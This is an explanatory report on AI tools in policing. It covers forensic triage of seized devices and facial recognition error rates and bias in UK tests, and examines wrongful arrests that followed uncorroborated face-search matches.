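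Delays are particularly harmful in child abuse cases. Olliers Solicitors' *Why Do Indecent Images Investigations Take So Long?* summarises an April 2026 inspection report, which found that device examinations took up to two years in some regions and that some investigators had as many as 54 active cases. Referrals from the National Crime Agency to local forces rose from 12,469 in 2023 to 20,704 in 2024. Some forces could scan a suspect's devices during a home visit, while others lacked the equipment and seized everything.

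Written material also takes time to examine. *Human‐supervised LLM triage of pig butchering complaints* concerns a fraud in which criminals win a victim's affection and then persuade them to invest in fake cryptocurrency schemes. Processing one complaint by hand can take about two hours. At that rate, the 273 cases in a Californian public database would take nearly 550 hours.

The work also harms the people who do it. Forensic Focus' *The Sound Of Silence* (2026) reports evidence that a fifth of the people who examine seized devices have thoughts of suicide or self-harm at a clinically significant level. Sarah Morris, a professor of digital forensics, told the Lords committee that the field had a massive mental health problem and that most of the people she knew who had left it did so for reasons other than retirement. When asked what the committee's most important recommendation should be,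 she chose better mental health support.

Triage may do little to reduce an analyst's exposure to images of abuse. If the relevant images on the example drive show abuse, an analyst who opens the tool's selection still sees 950 of the 1,000, and sees them in 28 hours instead of 556. Hash matching helps more, because nobody has to look again at a picture that someone has already classified. A classifier helps if it lets an analyst stop early, or if a laboratory divides the selected images among several people.

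The Lords committee accepted that AI might help to analyse large volumes of data, but said that current models struggle to do this reliably enough for criminal justice. This is a good reason not to let a model decide what a device contains, but a weaker reason not to let it choose which file an analyst opens first, provided the other files remain available.

### Deciding when to stop

The tool may set the order in which files are examined, but a person has to decide when to stop and record the reason. This is because a ranking has no built-in stopping point, and the software can't measure how much a missed file would matter.

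How far down the ranked list investigators should look depends on the purpose of the examination. If they want to charge someone with possessing illegal images, they may find enough evidence in the first few hundred files. If they are trying to find out whether the suspect has abused a child, they should go much further, because one photograph near the bottom of the list could matter more than everything above it. In a fraud case, they also have to look for documents that help the defence, which a tool trained to find incriminating messages may rank last.

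The number of relevant files in each new batch helps the analyst decide when to stop. If the last 1,000 files contained only three relevant ones, continuing down the list may not be worth the time. But a low yield may also mean that the tool can't recognise a certain type of evidence. Steve Rick, who runs a digital forensics company, told the Lords that police had tried using AI to translate Albanian, but that Albanian gangsters speak in the vernacular. A model that misses the slang could rank an entire conversation low, so the analyst also needs to open random files from the rest of the drive.

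The record should give the software version and threshold, the number of files opened, the yield of the last batch, and the size and result of the random sample. It should also give the real reason for stopping, even if that was lack of time. A defence lawyer who knows that nobody opened 190,000 files can ask for a search of them, but cannot learn of them from a report that says only that police "examined" the drive. A study led by University College London, summarised in Digital Forensics Magazine (2026), also calls for defensible selection criteria and auditable decisions, starting with the choice of which devices to seize.

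These records will matter more if the law changes as planned. Police officers in England and Wales currently have to review and summarise by hand every file that could be relevant to an investigation. In July 2026 the Home Office announced legislation to let officers use AI to identify and sort these files. It also announced trials of tools that summarise digital material automatically, but an officer who reads only a summary can't tell what it leaves out.

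Officers also need enough experience to recognise a poor selection. Marina Ahmad, a London Assembly member, warns in a report that new officers who never trawl through evidence may not learn to question an AI tool's answers, according to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*. She recommends that they keep doing some of this work by hand. Checking random samples of the files the software did not select would give them regular practice.

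## The error rates and bias tests to ask for before relying on a result

A laboratory can check its triage tool by opening a random sample of the files the tool left out. Nobody yet knows who the person in a face search image is, so an investigator who receives a candidate match has no equivalent check. The investigator depends on tests that other people ran on other images, sometimes with another version of the software. The results are often reported as a single figure, such as "99 per cent accurate", which can mean several different things.

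### Choosing the denominator

According to POST, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system gave 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct and ten were false. POST puts the false positive rate at 0.0003 per cent, which must be a share of all the faces scanned, more than three million. As a share of alerts, the ten errors come to about 0.5 per cent, roughly 1,600 times as high.

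In the early London trial that White and colleagues described, mistaken alerts made up 0.1 per cent of faces scanned but 80 per cent of all alerts. A passer-by who wants to know the risk of a mistaken alert needs the first figure, while an officer looking at an alert needs the second.

Suppose a force runs 1,000 retrospective searches, each for a different person, against a gallery of 180,000 images, and 100 of those people are in the gallery. At a false positive identification rate of 5.5 per cent, about 50 of the 900 searches for people who are not in the gallery will return a stranger. At a hit rate of 99 per cent, 99 of the other 100 searches will return the right person.

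| What the tester divides the 50 errors by | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 162 million comparisons with people who are not in the gallery | 0.00003% |
| 900 searches for people who are not in the gallery | 5.5% |
| All 1,000 searches | 5% |
| About 150 searches that returned someone | 33% |

A company could truthfully advertise the first row as 99.99997 per cent accuracy. An investigator assessing a candidate needs the last row, which no test can supply because it depends on what share of the people the police search for are in the gallery. A test can measure the hit rate and the false positive identification rate, and the investigator can put these, with a plausible value for that share, into the formula given earlier for the chance that a candidate is right.

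Hit rates need the same care because testers count hits differently. Some count a hit only when the right person ranks first, while others count one if he appears anywhere on a list of 200. A tester can also raise the hit rate by leaving out images that the software couldn't process. The National Physical Laboratory correctly counted such images as searches that returned nobody, which lowered the hit rate.

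### What NIST's results can and can't show

Vendors often quote NIST's tests, which use galleries of up to 12 million people. Recent leading algorithms do well in them, subject to Grother's conditions on image age and quality.

The still from the shop may not meet those conditions. Such tests use better images, and White and colleagues point out that vendors also know what types of image to expect and can prepare their algorithms for them. Their complaint that test galleries are often too small applies less to a gallery of 12 million, which is not much smaller than the national one.

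A live facial recognition system tested in connection with an Essex Police trial found 89 per cent of the people it should have found in a laboratory test, but 50.7 per cent in a field test, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* (2026). Its false positive rate rose from 0.002 per cent with a watchlist of 1,800 images to 0.017 per cent with one of 18,000. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the watchlist or gallery searched, even when the images are the same.

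The algorithm in a benchmark may also differ from the one the police use. The national database ran Cognitec software released in 2020, although the company had since updated it several times and NIST had recorded improvements (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). A good NIST result for the latest release would have been weak evidence about the older release that searched for the man at the till.

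Ratios between groups can mislead too. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, relays an example from the Federation of American Scientists. The best system as of March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50. If the men's rate is one in 100 million comparisons, the women's is about one in 280,000. If the men's rate is one in 100,000, the women's is about one in 280. The ratio is the same in both cases, but errors would be a thousand times as frequent in the second, so an investigator needs the rates themselves.

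### The test of the national database's software

The laboratory's test of the Cognitec software is more useful to British police than a general benchmark because it covers the version they were using and gives error rates at several thresholds.

The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies and pictures other people took indoors and outdoors with phones and cameras. The gallery held about 180,000 custody images of roughly 116,000 people, divided equally between Asian, black and white men and women.

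The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in the gallery to measure the hit rate, and another 3,914 with that photograph removed to measure the false positive identification rate.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive identification rate, everyone | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
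| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 increases the share of people in the gallery who are found by less than one percentage point. When the person is not in the gallery, a third of searches return a stranger, up from less than 3 per cent.

These images were easy, with the volunteers' eyes about 200 pixels apart. The study by Merino and colleagues found that untrained people struggled with faces at 30 pixels and below. The laboratory also left comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins out of the false positive rates. The twins' photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do, so the error rates do not apply if the thief has an identical twin in the gallery.

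### Error rates by ethnicity, sex and age

The most widely quoted results, at a threshold of 0.8, are false positive identification rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. The last column below shows what these rates would mean for an investigator if the hit rate were 99 per cent and one in ten of the people searched for were in the gallery.

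| Group in the probe images | False positive identification rate | Standard error | Returned candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.04 | 99.6% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1.1 | 73% |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.5 | 67% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.3 | 96% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.6 | 53% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% | 1.5 | 68% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 99% |

The same software at the same threshold therefore produces leads that are nearly certain to be correct for one group but have little better than an even chance of being correct for another. The overall figure for black people is also a poor guide to the risk for any one black person, because it averages a very low rate for men with a very high rate for women. A force that asked only for results by ethnicity would overestimate the risk for black men and underestimate it for black women.

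The investigator can't read the last column as the chance for a particular case, because it assumes good images, a gallery of 180,000 and the same share of people in the gallery for every group.

The people at risk of being wrongly listed are those in the gallery who resemble the person in the probe image, and most of them belong to the same group as that person. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of probe images from each group, the laboratory found that black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4 per cent. When it weighted the probe images to match national arrest figures, white men's share rose to 29 per cent and black women's fell to 9 per cent, although black women account for only about 1 per cent of those arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can have more effect on who is wrongly listed than the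 algorithm's bias does.

High thresholds create a different inequality. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates for any group, but its hit rate was 97.9 per cent for Asian people, 91.3 per cent for white people and 86.9 per cent for black people. A missed match does little harm to the person in the probe image but harms the victims of the crime, so a force that wants equal treatment has to check both the false candidate rate and the hit rate for each group.

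### How much the test can prove

The standard errors in the table show how much the results might have differed with other volunteers. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 tests. For black people the interval runs from 2.6 to 8.4 per cent. The chance that a returned candidate is right is then between about 57 and 81 per cent, before allowing for any difference between the test and casework.

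The intervals are wide because the test had many images but few people. The 111 black volunteers provided roughly 1,100 searches. If those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.7 percentage points, but the laboratory reports 1.5. Someone who has a lookalike in the gallery will probably trigger a false match with several photographs, so a tester learns much less from ten pictures of one person than from pictures of ten people. A vendor who advertises a test on a million images should say how many people the images show.

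The method is unreliable for very low rates. For white people, subtracting two standard errors from 0.04 per cent gives a negative number. The standard error is as large as the rate, as happens when a single volunteer causes all the false positives. If one more of the 168 white volunteers had had a lookalike who appeared in every search, the rate would have been about 0.6 per cent. That is still far below the rate for black people, so the difference between the groups is solid, but the exact ratio is uncertain. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that black women got false positives almost 100 times as often as white women at certain settings. The claim is accurate, but the white women's rate in that comparison is 0.1 per cent, with an equally large standard error.

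A result of zero needs an interval too. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives in 3,914 searches. By the rule of three, which the previous section used for discarded files, the true rate could be as high as 0.08 per cent if every search were independent. Counting the 401 people instead of the searches gives an upper limit of about 0.75 per cent.

A finding of "no statistically significant difference" also doesn't show that error rates are equal across groups. The laboratory says the differences between groups at a threshold of 0.85 were too small to assess as significant, but the error rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white women. With so few errors, the test could not distinguish a real difference from chance.

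A tester can also find a difference where none exists. In 20 comparisons between groups that don't really differ, about one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The laboratory acknowledges this but decided not to correct for it. The difference by ethnicity would remain significant after any reasonable correction, but the overall difference between men and women might not.

### From the test gallery to the national one

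The national gallery is about a hundred times the size of the laboratory's test gallery and has a different mix of people. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, white women account for about 13 per cent of arrests and black women for 1 per cent. If the 19 million custody images match those proportions, the national gallery holds about 84 times as many images of white women as the test gallery, but only about six times as many of black women.

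A rough estimate of the effect assumes that false candidates always come from the same group as the person in the probe image, and that comparisons are independent. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate would rise from 0.1 to about 8 per cent for white women and from 9.9 to about 49 per cent for black women.

The calculation shows that an investigator can't assume either the rates or the ratio between them will stay the same in a gallery with a different size or mix. In the example, the ratio falls from about 100 to 6, while the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 40. These figures aren't a forecast, because the starting rate for white women is very uncertain, the arrest figures cover only 2020 to 2022, and many people have several images in the gallery. To find the real figures, someone has to run the test on the national gallery, or on one with the same size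 and mix.

### How the police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Home Office tests found higher false positive rates for women than for men as early as 2022, according to Wilding and Boffey. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, but lowered it again that November.

According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the share of searches that returned a potential match dropped from 56 to 14 per cent at the higher setting. The documents say the change greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a previously effective tactic now gave them results of limited benefit.

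The drop from 56 to 14 per cent in the share of searches that returned somebody doesn't show how many good leads the police lost. If stills from real cases scored like the laboratory's photographs, even the strictest threshold in the test would have kept about nine in ten of the right people. The 14 per cent would then include nearly all the right people the software could find, and roughly three-quarters of the searches that used to return somebody would have returned only strangers. If the stills were much worse, as they probably were, the higher threshold would also have removed many of the right people, because their scores would have been low too.

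The police could have found out which was closer to the truth by taking old cases in which fingerprints or DNA later established who was in the still, searching with those stills at both settings, and counting how often each setting returned the right person. Solved cases aren't typical, but this would have been better evidence than the number of searches that returned someone.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. This software does involve that trade-off, but the police had more than two options. A force could use the stricter setting by default and let an investigator request a looser one in a murder or an abduction, with the reason recorded. The investigator would then know that the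 candidate came from a search with a much higher false positive rate.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. The Home Office has said the hit rate was over 99 per cent at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate is 99.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and clearly exceeds 99 per cent only at lower thresholds. If the operational setting is 0.75, the false positive identification rate for black women in the test was 38.5 per cent, not 9.9 per cent.

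More recent figures also suggest a loose setting. CaraComp reports that, according to the police inspectorate, 74 per cent of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. If that is right, and half of the people were in the gallery and the software found all of them, about 48 per cent of the other searches still returned the wrong person. If fewer of the people were in the gallery, the false positive rate was higher.

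The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said on 5 December 2025 that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs did, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Investigators who ask for test results should therefore ask for unpublished ones too.

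Live systems raise the same questions about thresholds. POST says the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts occurred at a threshold of 0.6, but Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes the force's annual report as saying it has used 0.64 since July 2024. The difference could matter because, in the laboratory's earlier test of another company's live software, false positives increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and affected more black people than Asian or white people, as Computer Weekly reports.

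### The test of the replacement

The National Physical Laboratory ran the same test on the Idemia algorithm that the government plans to introduce in 2027, with the same volunteers and number of searches. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery.

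Idemia's lowest similarity score for the right person was 3,981, and its highest for a stranger, when the volunteer was not in the gallery, was 3,051. Any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, gave a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false positive identification rate of zero for every group.

The new algorithm does make errors at looser thresholds, so it can be compared with the old one. The table uses settings at which the two have similar overall error rates.

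| Group in the probe images | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Idemia's error rates were much more even. Black women still had the highest rate, but none of the differences at this setting was statistically significant. At a looser setting, with an overall rate of 5 per cent, the rate was 9.1 per cent for black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. That difference also narrowly missed significance, and the test included only 60 black women, so it would be wrong to conclude that the bias has gone.

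Bias can also change direction from one product to another. At strict thresholds, Cognitec had a lower hit rate for black men than for black women, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Idemia's hit rate was significantly lower for black women than for black men. A force that changes software therefore can't assume that the same groups will be disadvantaged.

The perfect result depends on the gap between 3,051 and 3,981, and casework will narrow that gap from both sides. In a gallery a hundred times as large, the best-scoring stranger will tend to score higher, while a blurred still will lower the right person's score. The two ranges will probably overlap, and someone will again have to choose between false candidates and missed ones. The Home Office says it will base the settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that the police can change them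 later as a matter of operational policy. What happened in November 2024 could therefore happen again. After any change, an investigator should ask for error rates at the new setting.

The law the government announced in November 2026 would require forces to show evidence from independent tests that the technology doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race, according to Biometric Update. The laboratory's report on Idemia would provide such evidence, at least for thresholds within that gap, but its report on Cognitec would not, because the laboratory found significant differences by ethnicity, sex and age. How much such a rule achieves will depend on whether it requires results at the threshold a force uses, with images like those in its cases.

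### Testing the software and the analyst together

The laboratory tested only the software and did not assess any correction of bias by human operators. The Home Office relies heavily on those operators, and says that police reissued their training and guidance to make sure the bias does not influence investigations.

A reviewer who is equally good with all groups doesn't remove the bias, however. In 1,000 searches for black women and 1,000 for white people, none of whom are in the gallery, the software in the laboratory's test would return a stranger in 99 of the searches for black women and fewer than one of those for white people at a threshold of 0.8. If reviewers accepted 21 per cent of the wrong faces, as untrained volunteers did with the hardest false matches, investigators would receive about 21 wrong leads from the searches for black women and practically none from those for white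 people. Reviewers would remove about four-fifths of the wrong leads without changing the ratio between the groups.

Reviewers could also make the ratio worse, since White and colleagues note that people tend to make more errors with faces of other ethnicities. Or they could improve it. There is a hint of this in the Australian passport study, where participants did slightly better with applicants who were not white. Only a test that includes the reviewers can show which happens in a given police force.

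Multiplying the software's error rate by a reviewer's score on some other test does not give a reliable error rate for the two together. False matches that clear a stricter threshold are harder to spot, so a force that changes its threshold also changes how hard the reviewer's job is. White and colleagues told Parliament that even the field trials of live systems had not reported how accurate the operators were.

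A proper test would use stills of volunteers from ordinary shop cameras. The testers would put custody-style photographs of half the volunteers into the gallery and slip searches using the stills into the reviewers' daily work. They would count how often a match to the right person reached an investigator, and how often a match to a stranger did.

Testers would need to run searches for about 300 volunteers who are not in the gallery, with no errors, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such searches lead to a wrong person. Doing that separately for each of the six groups in the laboratory's gallery would take about 1,800 volunteers, more than four times as many people as the laboratory had. A single force could hardly afford this, but the government could pay for one national test and repeat it when the software changes.

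Forces can't yet fill the gap with their own records. According to Biometric Update, the police inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used face searches. The inspectorate recommended that the police chiefs' council set requirements for that information by the end of 2027. In a Home Office survey of the database's users published at the same time, nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users replied, so the share among all users could be quite different.

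Audits are also patchy. Forces have to audit 1 per cent of their face search records. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none.

Even a compliant audit may check too few searches to rule out a high fault rate. A force with 25,000 searches a year has to check 250 of them, and if all are in order, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.2 per cent of its searches have the faults the auditor looked for. A force with 1,000 searches has to check only ten, and finding no faults in those ten is compatible with faults in a quarter of its searches.

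### What to request

An investigator won't get all of these answers in a shop theft case and doesn't need them before making a few enquiries. The answers matter more as the police come closer to an arrest, and a defence lawyer can ask for them later. If nobody can say what the threshold was, the investigator should assume there was none and that the search would have returned somebody no matter whose face was in the still.

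| Ask for | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Software version | The release that ran this search, and whether the test results come from the same release |
| Threshold | The setting for this search, the maximum length of the list, and any repeat of the search at a lower setting |
| Gallery | The number of images and people, the mix of groups, the date of the candidate's photograph, and whether the police should have deleted it |
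| Image edits | The original still, every change to it, and the result of a search with the unedited version |
| Results by group and image quality | Hit rate and false positive identification rate at that threshold, for people like the candidate and stills like this one, with the number of people in the test and confidence intervals |
| Analyst proficiency | The reviewer's score on lists of lookalikes, how many lists the test had, and when the reviewer took it |
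| Bias safeguards | What the reviewer knew about the case and the scores before judging, and whether a second analyst judged the faces blind |
| Audit results | How many searches the force audited, who audited them, what faults they found and what the force changed |

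## What investigators do with a match, and how wrongful arrests follow

In 2026 some British investigators did not know that a face search result is intelligence, not evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Inspectors from HMICFRS visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency that March and April, and published their report in November. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a search, according to LBC, but in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the software, which the inspectors said led to "inappropriate investigative action".

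Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search, so many leads go to the officers least likely to know what to do with them.

### Inspections, a survey and audits in Britain

The inspectors found that investigators didn't always corroborate a potential match before acting on it. Supervisors have little chance of spotting such cases afterwards, because only 12 of the 43 forces had audited as many search records as they should have. Big Brother Watch says the inspection also found that forces failed to record how they use searches, so a person could become a suspect without a written reason.

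Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him with CCTV footage, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Choudhury said he had never been to Milton Keynes. Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours. It also lists a roofer in Harlesden whose wrongful arrest led to a court appearance.

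The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias in the national database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but this doesn't show that it hadn't. To find out, someone would have to know which arrests were wrong, which of those began with a search, and whether a less biased algorithm would have left the arrested person off the list. A force could test the last point by searching the same gallery again with the Idemia software, but only if it had kept the still and a record of the original search.

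Most of the inspectorate's 16 recommendations concern rules, training and records. By 30 June 2027, every force should have its own policy, and the College of Policing should have reviewed its training for database users and added guidance to the national training for investigators. Officials should carry out more data protection impact assessments (written studies of the risks of using personal data) and review the audit requirements. The police chiefs' council should set rules for telling the public about searches, and the Home Office should consider legislation and require a statutory code of practice. By the end of 2027, there should also be independent oversight of every police use of facial recognition, and a national system with mandatory training.

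Training investigators makes sense, because the existing guidance is mostly for the people who operate the database. But none of the recommendations that Biometric Update lists would stop an officer from arresting somebody on an uncorroborated match, because they all depend on the officer knowing that a match needs corroboration and having time to look for it.

Even some operators are unsure of the rules. The Home Office survey published alongside the inspection drew responses from 779 of roughly 6,000 eligible users. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Investigators who only receive the results may well know less.

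The ICO found similar weaknesses in five audits of forces in England and Wales. In August 2026 the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reported that the forces generally complied better with data protection law in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches. The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight, better records, checks on accuracy and bias, and assurance that forces obtained their images from appropriate sources. It made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

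The ICO gave Greater Manchester Police only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches, because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, the force ran 5,290 searches of the database in 2023–24, more than Police Scotland did. The ICO examined how forces handle personal data, so even a better rating would not show that a force's investigators corroborate their leads.

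### Jalil Richardson's 86 days in jail

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park. He learned it was stolen and reported it to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Investigators ran the seller's face from surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

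Before anyone acted on that figure, an analyst should have explained that it did not mean there was an 85 per cent chance that Richardson was the seller. The investigators should also have asked how many faces the software had compared and how good the still was.

Investigators also didn't check Richardson's whereabouts. He lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away, and his time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. His address alone didn't clear him, since people travel, but it was a good reason to ask whether he had been in Florida. A call to his employer might have settled the question, but Richardson says that nobody contacted him or tried to find out, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

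Investigators showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. Reason magazine found no other investigative step between the search and the arrest. Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in custody there and another 53 in jail in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

### Kimberlee Williams and the missing face search

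In December 2019, a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a SunTrust branch in Potomac, Maryland, and cameras recorded her. A bank investigator posted the pictures on CrimeDex, an online community where police and corporate investigators exchange tips. Someone replied that facial recognition software suggested the woman was Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. *‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, could not establish who sent the tip.

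The police therefore had a candidate from a search they had not run. Without knowing who ran it, they couldn't check the software, the gallery, the threshold or the rest of the candidate list, or find out whether a trained reviewer had looked at the faces. They could have run a documented search of their own or treated the name as an anonymous tip.

In March 2020 the bank investigator told police in Montgomery County about Williams and mentioned the software. About a week later he wrote to police in two neighbouring counties, Prince George's and Anne Arundel, about similar frauds there. He wrote that the woman "was recognized" as Williams but did not mention a face search. An officer could easily have taken that to mean somebody who knew Williams had seen the pictures.

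Officers in all three counties compared the bank's pictures with photographs of Williams and thought they showed the same woman. Their incident reports and charging documents give no sign that anyone checked where she had been or whether she had any connection to Maryland. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* says she was in Oklahoma with her family, celebrating Christmas and her daughter's birthday.

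Two of the forces also cited her convictions for cheque fraud. These were probably weaker evidence than they seemed, because the bank investigator had said the identification was made by comparison with arrest photographs, and any lookalike found that way will have some police history.

The last check before an arrest is judicial. In Maryland, a court commissioner decides whether the police have probable cause, and Anne Arundel police cited this review when they defended their procedures. But the Montgomery detective's application did not mention the face search, so the commissioner had no reason to ask about it. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told the Post that leaving out the search hides the unreliable step in the investigation.

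Williams faced 16 charges, 12 of them felonies. In June 2021 guards at an army base in Oklahoma checked her identity card while she was delivering food, and police arrested her on the Maryland warrants. At her interview in July she offered to take a polygraph test and said relatives could confirm where she had been. An officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you." She spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed. She learned of the face search only years later, after the time limit for suing had passed.

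### Why a line-up cannot confirm a lookalike

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's photo among photos of people known to be innocent, called fillers. Police choose fillers who look like the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. This works fairly well if the police suspect him because of a fingerprint. There is then no particular reason for an innocent suspect to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so in a line-up of six, even a witness who always picks somebody has only about a one-in-six chance of picking him.

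A face search breaks this arrangement because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. The fillers resemble the suspect, so they resemble the culprit only indirectly. An innocent suspect may then be the best likeness in the line-up, and a careful witness with a good memory may choose him for that reason. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in its lawsuit for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after another search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, students made much the same mistake when they picked top-ranked strangers out of line-ups.

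Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the top candidate is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60 per cent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, a pick has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the chance of guilt to 60 per cent. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 and the chance rises to 27 per cent. An investigator who assumes the 10 per cent rate when the 40 per cent rate applies will badly overestimate the case against the suspect.

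A second witness adds less evidence than one might expect, because a lookalike who fools one witness tends to fool another. An officer who compares the photographs, as officers did in all three Maryland counties, is prone to the same mistake. In a letter to Montgomery County's police chief, the ACLU (2026) argues that a search result followed only by a visual comparison can never justify an arrest.

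Police could perhaps make the line-up fairer by choosing fillers who also resemble the person on camera, for example from lower down the same candidate list. They would have to know that those people were innocent, and the line-up would still be a test of resemblance.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

An investigator can judge whether a piece of evidence is independent of the face match by asking whether it is more likely to implicate an innocent lookalike than any other innocent person. A witness is more likely to pick a lookalike from a line-up, but a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have left fingerprints on the till, to have had his phone near the scene or to have the stolen money in his bank account.

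Location evidence can be decisive when the suspect lives far from the crime. Suppose a candidate in Charlotte has a 20 per cent chance of being the man who sold a car in Jacksonville. Suppose also that there was an 80 per cent chance the seller had his own phone with him, and that one innocent Charlotte resident in 1,000 was in Jacksonville that day. If phone records place the candidate's phone in Jacksonville, the likelihood ratio is 800 and the chance that he is the seller rises to 99.5 per cent. If they place it in Charlotte, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Time cards showing him at work would reduce it further.

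The same kind of record may be weak evidence in another case. The man at the top of the list for the theft from the till lives two streets from the shop, so his phone would probably be nearby whether or not he was the thief. The police would need something more specific, such as his fingerprints, the cash or the clothes in the footage.

These records can be wrong about where someone was, because a phone isn't always with its owner and a colleague can clock in for somebody else. Phone and bank records can also take time to obtain, and asking an employer may alert a guilty suspect. But an investigator can start with what the suspect offers. Williams told the police whom they could ask, and checking for card payments in Oklahoma on the days of the frauds would have helped to show whether her relatives were right.

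A different case from Jacksonville shows why police need independent evidence even when the software finds the right face. An undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl received two photographs from a man on a dating app. Police searched a Florida database with them, got a candidate and arrested him. The photographs did show the arrested man, a supermarket assistant manager, but a sex offender had copied them from his Facebook page. After the manager posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant. Police needed evidence of who controlled the account, such as its login records, which better face-matching software could not have provided.

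### One tool among several

Asked about Richardson, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox". It said people were wrong to assume the search was the deciding factor in his arrest. Anne Arundel police said they independently investigate and corroborate outside tips before seeking charges. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, said they took additional steps "independent of AI" before seeking charges against a Tennessee woman. She spent about six months in jail until a court dismissed the case.

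This is a fair description of how an investigation should work. T. K. Waters, Jacksonville's sheriff, set a similar standard when discussing the Dillon case, saying he would throw out an officer who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause. But the number of tools matters less than whether any of them could have exposed the error. In Richardson's case, the only other tool Reason could identify was the line-up, where a witness would tend to pick a lookalike. A force that wants to use this defence should be able to name evidence that didn't depend on the suspect's face.

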